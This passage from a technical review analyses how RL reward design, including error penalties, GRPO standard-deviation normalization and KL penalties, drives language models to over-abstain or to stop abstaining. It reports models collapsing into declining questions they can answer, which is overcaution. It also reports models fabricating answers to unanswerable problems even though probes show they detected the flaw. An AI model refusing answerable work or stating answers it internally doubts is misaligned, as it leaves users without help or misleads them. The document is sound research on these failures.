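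A model that answers everything or declines everything may also be doing the best it can if it can't tell which questions it is likely to get right. One simulation by Che and colleagues uses questions that a model gets right either 90% or 20% of the time, in equal numbers. If the model can't tell the two types apart, it has to treat every question as having a 55% chance of success. It should then answer everything at a penalty of 1 and nothing at a penalty of 4.5. If it could tell them apart, it would answer the easier half at 4.5 and earn an average of 0.45 on each of those questions.

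The derivation also treats the model's ability as fixed, but training can raise p. How much this increases the best available reward depends on the penalty. At λ = 1, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increases that reward from 0.2 to 0.8. At λ = 10, the same improvement adds nothing, because declining is still the best option at p = 0.9. Mohamadi and colleagues caution against treating the models they trained with different penalties as one model with different thresholds. Each has learned its own way of answering, so p for the same question can differ between them.

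Finally, the derivation assumes that training maximizes the reward completely and that nothing else enters the objective. A KL penalty changes the optimum slightly. For a model that can only answer or decline, and can adjust each question independently, Che and colleagues derive the best policy under a penalty with coefficient β:

log-odds of answering = starting log-odds + ((1 + λ)p − λ) / β

A KL penalty turns the sharp threshold into a steep slope. Suppose the model initially answers 90% of the time, with λ = 1 and β = 0.04. The best policy then answers about 6% of the time at p = 0.4 and 99.9% of the time at p = 0.6, and it passes 50% at p = 0.46 instead of 0.50. Chow's rule therefore still closely describes the optimum under a KL penalty of ordinary size, although Che and colleagues also prove that gradient training can end up far from that optimum.

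## How training updates move the output mix

Training may never reach the policy that earns the most reward. Each update is small, depends on a handful of sampled outputs, and changes parameters that the model uses for all questions. A model can therefore end up declining questions when answering would earn more reward, or never declining at all, even if the reward favors declining some questions.

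### Outputs the model never samples

GRPO compares only outputs that the model has produced. If a model declines a question with a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight outputs contains a non-answer less than 1% of the time. The figure is 8% if the probability is 1%, and 57% if it is 10%. A group without a non-answer provides no evidence that declining would have scored better. Updates that make a wrong answer less likely spread the freed probability over everything else the model might write, including other wrong answers.

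An early stage of training can therefore prevent a later one from restoring non-answers. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. In the second stage, a non-answer earned a reward whenever no output in its group was correct. When the first stage had rewarded only correct answers, the model had stopped declining, so the second stage had no non-answers to reward and the non-answer rate was still zero at the end. When the researchers used the second-stage reward on half of the questions from the start, the finished model declined 40.6% of the test questions.

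Another remedy is to train the model to give non-answers before reinforcement learning begins. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this with supervised fine-tuning on medical questions. One replaces a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know", which only makes non-answers available for sampling. The other replaces the answers to questions that the model got wrong, so it also links declining to the model's own errors.

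### Groups with and without a correct answer

Once the model produces non-answers, whether training makes them more or less likely depends on the other outputs in the group, as in the football example. Wei and colleagues use the simplest case, a group of one non-answer and one wrong answer. A reward that scores the two equally changes nothing, while the three-level TruthRL reward gives the non-answer an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, so the model becomes more likely to decline.

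In larger groups, the three-level reward favors declining whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. *TIAR* (2026) expresses this as a fixed threshold of one half on the share of attempts that are correct.

Wei and colleagues tracked both kinds of group while training Llama 3.1 8B. The share of non-answers rose throughout training in groups with only wrong answers and non-answers, and fell in groups with non-answers and at least one correct answer. Their name for the second kind, "anti-abstention" groups, is too broad, because some of these groups still reward abstaining. For example, a group of eight with one correct answer, one non-answer and six wrong answers has an average reward of −0.625, so the update still favors the non-answer. Questions also move between the two kinds as the model changes, which may explain part of either trend.

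Gao and colleagues found that early in training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on hard questions, most of the groups that affect how often the model declines contain no correct answer. They argue that this drives models into an "abstention trap". When they trained Llama with the three-level reward, accuracy dropped early at all three batch sizes they tried. At the smallest, 64, the model soon declined every question, so every output earned the same reward and learning stopped.

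When training pushes the model towards declining a question, the push is mostly right for that question, because the model has just failed at it several times. The push does damage if it also makes the model decline questions it can answer. Whether that happens depends on how the model's decisions on different questions are connected.

### How answering can die out

Che and colleagues offer the most detailed theory of how training updates move the output mix. In their theory, the model answers with probability σ(v), where v is the log-odds of answering and σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward for answering is m = (1 + λ)p − λ, and the average reward for the question is σ(v) × m.

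A gradient step moves v in proportion to the slope of the training objective:

slope from the reward = σ′(v) × m

slope from the KL penalty = −σ′(v) × β(v − v₀)

where v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the weight on the penalty. Both slopes contain the factor σ′(v), which equals σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). It measures how much the probability of answering responds to a small change in v, and it approaches zero as answering becomes either very rare or nearly certain.

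For a question with p = 0.3 and an error penalty of 1, m = −0.4. The model initially answers it 90% of the time, and β is 0.04. A negative slope makes answering less likely.

| Probability of answering | σ′(v) | Slope from the reward | Slope from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.090 | −0.036 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.100 | +0.022 |
| 10% | 0.090 | −0.036 | +0.016 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.0040 | +0.0027 |
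| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −0.00040 | +0.00036 |

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, but its effect weakens just as the model gets far away. The same factor weakens the reward's effect on questions that the model should answer. If p is 0.9, the reward's slope is +0.2 when the model answers half the time, but only +0.0008, or 250 times smaller, when it answers 0.1% of the time.

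On its own, this slows training but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. If v could be adjusted separately for each question, training with a small β would still end close to Chow's rule.

A model doesn't have separate parameters for each question, however. In the simplified version that Che and colleagues analyse,

v = a + bφ

where φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that varies with the question, and a and b are the same for all questions. This is what they mean by a shared, bounded readout. When the model fails at hard questions, training lowers a, which makes it less likely to answer easy questions too.

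For a collapse to occur in this analysis, answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share such a readout, and declining must be a separate action that the model can choose during training. The collapse disappears if any one of these conditions is missing. (Che and colleagues' own remedy removes the last one, by making the model always answer and report its confidence.)

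The training mixture in their experiments can create much stronger pressure to answer less often than to answer more often. They used an error penalty of 4.5, which puts the answering threshold at a success rate of 0.82. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on the hard questions, which made up 80% of the mixture, and at least 90% of the time on the easy ones, which made up the rest. Answering earns −3.13 on average on a hard question with a 25% success rate, and +0.73 on an easy question with a 95% success rate. If the model answers both kinds equally often, slightly lowering that rate for both gains about 17 times as much reward on the hard questions as it loses on the easy ones.

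The average reward rises during such a collapse. In this mixture, answering everything earns −2.36 per question, declining everything earns 0, and the best policy earns 0.15. A model that goes from answering everything to declining everything therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so the reward curve climbs steeply and then levels off, much as it would in a successful run. Someone monitoring only the reward would have little reason to worry, but measuring coverage separately on questions that the model can answer would reveal the problem at once.

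The KL penalty can't rule this outcome out, because it stays finite even if the model stops answering entirely. For a model that starts by answering 99.9% of the time, the penalty for never answering is 6.9β, or 0.35 at β = 0.05, far less than the reward gained. The penalty averages over outputs from the model in training, so an output that has become rare hardly counts. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, fades in the same way. A KL penalty in the opposite direction would work better, because it averages over outputs from the starting model, which mostly answers, and so grows without limit as answers disappear.

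Recovery is possible but slow. Because φ never exceeds 1, the term bφ can lift v by at most b. If a has fallen far, b must match it in magnitude before the model answers even its safest questions more than half the time. Che and colleagues show that b grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the time needed grows exponentially with how far b must rise. In one simulation, the best policy answered 46.9% of questions, but after 10,000 steps the trained model, choosing its likelier action each time, answered none. With an unbounded signal in place of the bounded one, the model recovered by about step 10,000.

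### What dividing by the standard deviation does

This analysis assumes that each update follows the true gradient of the objective. GRPO's updates don't, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, this leaves only the sign of the difference in reward. A wrong answer paired with a non-answer therefore gets an advantage of −1 whether the penalty for the error is one point or ten.

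Larger groups behave the same way when answers are rare. Suppose a group of eight contains one answer with reward r and seven non-answers with reward 0. The mean is r/8 and the standard deviation is √7|r|/8. The answer's advantage is then

(r − r/8) / (√7|r|/8) = ±√7 ≈ ±2.65

with a plus sign if it is correct and a minus sign if it is wrong. The size of r cancels out.

| The single answer | Reward | Minus the mean | Also divided by the standard deviation |
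|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 1 | −1 | −0.88 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 4.5 | −4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, λ = 9 | −9 | −7.88 | −2.65 |

If the answer has probability p of being correct, its average advantage is √7(2p − 1). This is positive whenever p is above 1/2, so the effective threshold for answering is 1/2 whatever the penalty λ. At λ = 4.5, a model that is right 70% of the time should decline. Subtracting only the mean gives its answers an average advantage of −0.57, which correctly discourages answering. Also dividing by the standard deviation changes the average advantage to +1.06, which encourages answering.

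When answers are common, the penalty regains some influence because groups contain several answers with different rewards. On questions with p between 1/2 and the intended threshold, the updates raise the answer rate when it is low and reduce it when it is high. Che and colleagues show that the rate settles at a level that shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size, so it can still be high in small groups. Adding up every possible group of eight for p = 0.7 and λ = 4.5 gives a balance where the model answers about 70% of the time, even though never answering would maximize the expected reward.

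Che and colleagues tested this by training only a four-parameter switch on top of a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B. When answers were rare, the updates were equally strong at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the penalty began to matter fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

An experiment in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) may show a similar effect in full training runs. The researchers trained models with TruthRL, giving 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for a non-answer from −1 to 0. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little after that, even though the ideal threshold for answering keeps rising, from 0 at a reward of −1 to 5% at −0.9, 25% at −0.5 and 50% at 0. Normalization would contribute to such a drop, because in a group of only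 wrong answers and non-answers it makes a reward gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1. But the best policy would show a similar drop if the models had almost no chance of answering many questions correctly and a good chance on most others. Wei and colleagues, however, saw a gradual response, with non-answers rising from 15.4% to 33.7% as the reward for them went from −0.5 to 0.5.

The same division by the standard deviation also distorts the confidence that models state. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives a bias towards overconfident predictions from this division and finds that removing it largely eliminates the bias. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trained the much larger GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, found that the division made stated probabilities too extreme but left accuracy about the same. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the choice of advantage formula matters. In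 *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model of about 1 billion parameters scored 52.6% on school mathematics with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without division by the standard deviation or by output length. Those scores don't show whether removing the divisions would change how readily the model declines to answer.

Replacing groups that have identical rewards with newly sampled ones doesn't prevent a collapse either. When the answer rate is 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only non-answers. Replacing them makes each step larger but takes about 125 times as many samples, and Che and colleagues prove that the expected movement per sample stays the same.

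### Collapse in trained models

Che and colleagues also fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, using the 80/20 mixture of hard and easy ones. They used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalization can't explain what happened. The model had to begin with either an "answer" token or a "decline" token, and declining ended the output, so they could read the exact probability of answering from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

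The researchers measured the result on 500 separate easy questions. In all three seeds, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model could still answer correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer, with 256 attempts per question, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout.

A control run used the same questions and random draws and kept the KL penalty on every question, but set the reward advantages of the hard questions to zero. The median on the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds. So the penalties for failing at hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

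The reward and KL penalty gradients had also shrunk in the collapsed models, as predicted. On a fixed batch at the end of training, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty gradient was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B started more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to decline. During training, its median probability of answering the easy questions also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean recovered only to 0.65, so the model still declined a substantial minority of those questions. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0. One seed isn't enough to show whether late recovery is typical at this size.

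These experiments show that failures on some questions can make a model decline others, but they cover only one model family and short factual questions. The researchers built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and the model's first token determined whether it answered or declined. A model that can write "I'm not sure about this one" after several sentences of reasoning might behave differently. The proofs don't fully cover the experiments because they assume that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, whereas an ordinary language model uses the same ones for both. The control run shows that the questions influence each other, but not that a bounded signal keeps the model declining.

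A collapse into abstention requires that answering lose points on average, which helps to explain why the TruthRL reward doesn't always cause one. On the benchmark that Wei and colleagues trained on, Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents was initially right 48.8% of the time and wrong 43.5%, so answering everything would have roughly broken even at a penalty of 1. On Natural Questions, Gao and colleagues' Llama was right 38.7% of the time and wrong 55.3%, so answering everything would have lost points. Total abstention did occur there, but only at the smallest batch size. Normalization also does less harm at a penalty of 1, because a threshold of 1/2 is then the intended one.

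### When accuracy improves during training

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics rather than factual questions, using a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model was initially right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering everything would score worse than declining everything at any penalty above 2.3 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of about 9, both seeds collapsed to answering at most 3% of the test problems. At that penalty, answering a problem scores better than declining it only if the model is right more than about 90% of the time. A model that averages 70% almost certainly does that well on some problems, and the best policy would have kept answering those.

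At a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering in a single run, even though answering everything had lost points at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to training also making the model better at mathematics. If its success rate passes the threshold while it still answers often enough to learn, it starts answering more often again. If it stops answering before then, it has no answers left to learn from.

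They tested this explanation on a logic task with the same structure. The model could give one verdict for a guaranteed reward, or the opposite verdict for a larger reward that depended on a valid supporting argument. In a control called the lottery, the larger reward was given at random, at the model's initial success rate, so better arguments didn't raise the chance of receiving it. They compared nine pairs of runs in which the guaranteed reward was initially the better choice. The model kept attempting arguments in five of the nine ordinary runs and in none of the lottery runs. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Two ordinary runs with the same rewards looked alike for 30 steps, and then one recovered and the other didn't.

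Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov also measured how much an update on one question would change the model's choice of verdict on others. The effect was 1.03 times as large on questions with the opposite correct verdict as on questions with the same one. The model's verdicts therefore moved almost as if a single shared bias controlled them, which is the kind of connection Che and colleagues assume.

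If accuracy and silence compete in this way, the order of training matters. On the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov gave the risky verdict a very high reward for 100 steps, then lowered it. The model still gave that verdict in 89% to 99% of the cases where the verdict was correct. Four runs that used the lower reward from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small error penalty and raise it once accuracy has improved. Gao and colleagues' two-stage experiment suggests a limit to this approach, because their model stopped declining altogether when the first stage rewarded only correct answers. The early penalty has to be small enough for the model to keep answering, but large enough that it still sometimes says "I don't know".

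## Training that rewards only correct answers

Most reinforcement fine-tuning for mathematics gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and any other response 0, so guessing at a solvable problem never earns less on average than saying "I don't know". The effect on unsolvable problems is harder to predict. If the training data contains none, any change in how often a model declines them must carry over from training on solvable ones.

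### Four models trained on competition problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this carry-over in four models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first two are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition questions. Each run took 200 steps of PPO, with 1,024 problems per step, one output per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

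The researchers added an instruction to every question telling the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. Only that phrase in the box counted as a refusal. In the standard runs, every problem was supposed to have a solution, and a refusal earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

They tested refusal on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP consists of flawed word problems, of which they used 600. SelfAware has 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The third set was 246 hand-checked problems from their own dataset, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). To build it, they had OpenAI's o3-mini spoil DeepScaleR problems in one of five ways:

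| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Key information deleted | A runner's sponsors double their donation with each kilometre, but the problem omits the length of the race |
| Key information made ambiguous | "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles" |
| Unrealistic condition | A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Unrelated object | Three people share some marbles, and the question asks how many a fourth person has |
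| Question deleted | The problem describes two sisters' ages and then ends with "How?" |

Two authors checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged about 87% to be correct. Some of the others may still have had a solution.

Refusal rates fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the rate was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test. The paper's headline reduction of more than 80% is relative to a low starting point, since the models' average refusal rates across the tests were between 0 and 20% before training.

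The added instruction complicates the result. In a standard run, the model was told thousands of times that it could say "I don't know", but it never received a reward for doing so. It may have learned to ignore that particular instruction. If so, ordinary mathematics training, which doesn't include the instruction, could do less damage. A run without it would have tested this.

### Replacing a tenth of the problems

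As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems, on which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. The table shows refusal rates after standard training and after training that included the SUM problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
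| SelfAware | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| SUM | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.75 |

The remedy worked very well in the three larger models. It also worked on SelfAware, although the added training problems were all mathematical. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The SelfAware result is weak evidence for that, because this test used only unanswerable questions. A model that had learned to decline everything except well-formed mathematics problems would also score close to 1. Ruling this out would require testing the models on factual questions that have answers.

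### Why the smallest model barely changed

The same remedy had little effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the model did learn to decline when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data. Its average refusal rate across the tests rose to about 0.9, from around 0.15 at shares of 10% or less. Its accuracy on solvable problems stayed near 0.49, so it wasn't declining everything.

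The share of unanswerable problems is the only relevant factor that Shi and colleagues varied, and several explanations fit the result. One is that the model refused too rarely for training to reinforce refusal. At a 10% share, each step includes about 102 unanswerable problems, with one attempt at each. If the model declines one in 10,000 of them, it earns the reward for refusing about twice in the whole run, or about six times if the share is tripled.

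A similar failure in another small model supports this explanation. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite 2B on open-ended mathematics, rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. The model gave that reply to 0.03% of problems before training and to none afterwards, which they attribute to insufficient exploration. When they used supervised training to teach it to decline before the reinforcement training, it declined 39% of problems at the end. That run also gave a lower reward for non-answers, so the change in reward can't explain the increase.

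The solvable problems may also have pushed too hard in the other direction. Suppose a model can't yet tell the two kinds of problem apart, and an update makes it slightly more likely to decline everything. If a share u of the problems is unanswerable and the model solves a fraction a of the others, declining more often raises the average reward only when

u > (1 − u) × a

When 10% of the training problems are flawed, declining more often raises the average reward only if the model solves fewer than 11% of the solvable ones. At 30%, the limit is 43%, and at 50%, declining more often raises the reward unless the model solves them all. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 23% right on an Olympiad-level test after standard training. If its success rate on the training problems was similar, training would have pushed it to decline less overall at 10% and more at 30%. Llama got only 11% right on the same test,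 so it would have faced almost no pressure against declining at 10%. The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models got 25% right, so they faced about as much of this pressure as the smallest model, but they still learned to decline. They may have been better at spotting flawed problems, or more willing to decline at the start. Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The experiment also doesn't show that size was responsible. The smallest model was the only one specialised in mathematics, and it had a limit of 3,000 tokens per response instead of 8,000. Instruction training may matter too, since the two instruction-trained models often learned to decline within 50 steps, while the 7-billion-parameter base model took 100 to 150. A model that learned more slowly might have needed more than 200 steps. *Abstain-R1* shows that an instruction-trained model with 3 billion parameters can learn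 to decline through reinforcement learning without a supervised warm-up. Its refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 65.1%. But about 30% of its training questions were unanswerable, so this doesn't show whether 10% would have been enough.

### The cost in accuracy

The next table shows the change in accuracy on solvable problems, in percentage points, when SUM problems replaced 10% of the training data. The changes are calculated from the accuracies Shi and colleagues report.

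| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | −2 | −5 | −4 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| OlympiadBench | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Minerva | 0 | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| AMC 2023 | −10 | −8 | −7 | −3 |
| Average | −2.2 | −2.8 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

Two of the 32 differences printed in the paper don't match the values they compare. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.04, from 0.83 to 0.79, but the printed difference is −0.01. The smallest model's refusal rate on SelfAware rose by 0.19, from 0.16 to 0.35, but the printed difference is +0.15. Rounding could explain a discrepancy of only about 0.01, so either the values or the differences contain misprints. Neither error changes the overall pattern of results.

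The largest losses are on the AMC test, which has only 40 problems, so ten points equals four problems. Declining too often can hardly explain the smallest model's loss there, because it declined at most 4% of even the unanswerable mathematics problems. Chance is a more likely cause. For the other models, the accuracy figures don't show whether they declined solvable problems or got more of them wrong. Counting "I don't know" answers on the solvable tests would distinguish the two.

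Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 in Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions did not harm its performance on other tasks. But this training doesn't work in every setting. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested it on search agents, which look up information before answering. Reinforcement learning from scratch produced an agent that refused 52.2% of the time, while agents with a supervised warm-up kept answering unanswerable questions despite the training.

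### How much of the loss comes from reinforcement learning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to write out long chains of reasoning, lowered abstention by 24% on average. This figure, the most widely quoted on the subject, measures recall, the share of questions calling for abstention where the model did abstain. The benchmark is broad. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing context and no known answer.

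The 24% is an average over two pairs of models, and it is a drop in percentage points. In relative terms the two models lost 30% and 39% of their abstentions. Neither pair isolates reinforcement learning:

| Starting model | Model after further training | Training in between | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Supervised | 0.66 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | s1.1 32B | Supervised | 0.71 → 0.43 |
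| Tülu 3 70B, after preference training | Tülu 3 70B, final | Reinforcement learning | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | Tülu 3 8B, final | Reinforcement learning | 0.53 → 0.51 |

DeepSeek made its distilled model by training Llama to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The imitation may have passed on R1's tendency to answer, but reinforcement learning would then be at most an indirect cause of that tendency in the distilled model. The s1.1 model also came from supervised training on examples of reasoning.

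Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The last stage used PPO to reward correct answers in mathematics and compliance with instructions that a program can check. Recall fell by one or two points in this stage, after rising by ten at both model sizes in the preceding stage, which trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the final stage as degrading abstention. The drop is in the same direction as Shi and colleagues' result, but it is far smaller than 24 points and could be noise.

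They also count some hedged answers as abstentions. The language-model judge accepts a reply that expresses enough uncertainty, and for questions about recent events it accepts an approximate answer with a disclaimer. Some of the drop in abstentions may therefore come from hedged answers that became exact ones.

Longer reasoning can lower abstention even without further training. Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens, up to 4,096, raised its accuracy, but its abstention fell on UMWP and didn't improve on a version of GSM8K with missing context. Supervised training can also lower abstention. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which tested questions about dates and sequences of events, it made models answer more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. Reinforcement learning then increased correct abstention on the easier test and reduced it on the harder one.

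### Later experiments that remove or keep abstention

A comparison in *Abstain-R1* comes closest to repeating Shi and colleagues' result in a small model. After supervised training that included unanswerable questions, the 3-billion-parameter model declined 51.9% of the unanswerable test questions. A version whose GRPO training left out unanswerable questions declined 4.4%. If both versions had the same supervised training, reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the tendency to decline that the supervised stage had taught. However, the reward subtracted a point for declining an answerable question and nothing for a wrong answer, so it discouraged declining more strongly than a plain 1-or-0 reward would.

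Accuracy on answerable questions was 55.4% after supervised training and 67.5% in the GRPO version. The GRPO version scored higher mostly because it answered more of the questions. It declined only 0.5% of them, while the supervised model declined 17.3%. On the questions each model answered, accuracy was 67.0% for the supervised model and 67.8% for the GRPO version. The GRPO version may still have become more capable, since the additional questions it answered were probably harder than average.

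Rewards that treat non-answers the same as errors have also nearly eliminated non-answers on factual questions, as in the TruthRL experiments of Wei and colleagues. But this does not always happen. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correct mathematics answers and valid formatting, then tested it on AbstentionBench with and without a prompt that encouraged abstention. After training, abstention recall fell from 59.5% to 49.9% with the prompt but rose from 38.7% to 45.2% without it.

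That model has 14 billion parameters and also went through supervised training on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Still, the opposite changes suggest that training can make a model less responsive to an invitation to abstain while making it abstain more often without one. Shi and colleagues always included an invitation, so they couldn't have detected this difference.

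### Models that detect the flaw and still don't decline

A model may fail to decline because it hasn't noticed that a question is unanswerable, or because noticing doesn't change its output. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs of the second problem in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models SUM problems with instructions not to add assumptions and to say "I don't know" if information was missing.

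DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B declined 16.9% of the problems and made up an answer to 27.8%. On the remaining 55.3%, it reached no conclusion within the token limit, often while returning repeatedly to the same missing condition. Counting these truncated failures as confident answers would greatly overstate how often the model makes one up.

When the researchers interrupted such unfinished reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly declined at some point in more than half of cases. They could often also explain the flaw, although the request for an explanation already revealed that the question was unanswerable.

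Liu and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore contained useful information that the final output often didn't reflect. The probes may have been picking up on what the model had already written, such as a remark that a value was missing, so their accuracy doesn't prove that the model had made a separate, unstated judgement. When a probe classified a problem as unanswerable, the researchers interrupted the model and told it not to guess. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised refusals from 21.1% to 73.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 69.7% to 67.3%.

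Training on problems with missing information narrows the gap between detecting a flaw and declining to answer, but doesn't close it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on such problems. The model's refusal rate on underspecified questions rose from 18.6% to 52.7%, still below the 64.7% of cases in which its reasoning mentioned the missing information.

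Liu and colleagues didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether it caused the mismatch. Bottman and Oblomkov followed a 3-billion-parameter model through training on their logic task. The model learned to give the verdict with the guaranteed reward almost every time, even when that verdict was wrong, but a probe fitted before training could still read the correct verdict from the model's activations.

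## Training that pays for non-answers

When a reward gives nothing for "I don't know", training tends to remove that response. Researchers have tried to encourage it by penalizing wrong answers, so that a zero beats a wrong answer, or by giving points for non-answers. Small models trained with such rewards decline more often, and some decline almost everything.

### Logic puzzles at six penalties

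Mohamadi and colleagues tested the widest range of penalties on a small model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, with a separate run for each error penalty (λ). Each run made one pass through 80,000 puzzles in 312 steps. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest hard, as judged by how deeply the islanders' statements nested conditions. The runs had no KL penalty and used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so a larger penalty kept its full weight.

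| Error penalty λ | Easy puzzles declined | Hard puzzles declined | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0% | about 0% | about 15% |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 5–10% | 60–95% | under 2% |
| 10 | 97% near step 80, 10% by step 300 | over 95% | under 1% |
| 20 | all | all | none |

The pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. For example, the λ = 1 model reportedly solved 77.5% of test puzzles and declined 19.5%. That leaves 3% for errors and malformed outputs, but the stated figure is 2% or less.

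Mohamadi and colleagues take the spike at λ = 10 as evidence that the model was learning where declining pays, since it later solved easy puzzles again and so hadn't lost the ability. The penalty for malformed outputs suggests a more specific explanation. At the start, the model ran out of tokens on 25% of the easy puzzles. Each of these outputs cost 1.5λ, because the formatting penalty came on top of the charge for a wrong answer. Even if it had solved every other easy puzzle, its average reward for an attempt would have been

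0.75 − 0.25 × 1.5λ

which is negative for any λ above 2. At penalties of 10 and 20, the model therefore did better at first to decline even easy puzzles. Its outputs then became shorter and formatting errors almost disappeared, which made attempts worthwhile again. This is an interpretation, and it leaves something unexplained, because the average is also negative at λ = 5, where Mohamadi and colleagues report no such spike. An attempt lost less there (1.1 points on average, against 3.0 at λ = 10), which may have given the model time to shorten its outputs first. Runs with a higher token limit would test this.

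To recover, a model also needs some attempts to learn from. At the height of the spike, each training step still contained about 40 attempts at easy puzzles. The λ = 20 model declined everything, so it had none. This fits Bottman and Oblomkov's account of a race between accuracy and silence, but there was only one run per penalty, so chance may also have contributed.

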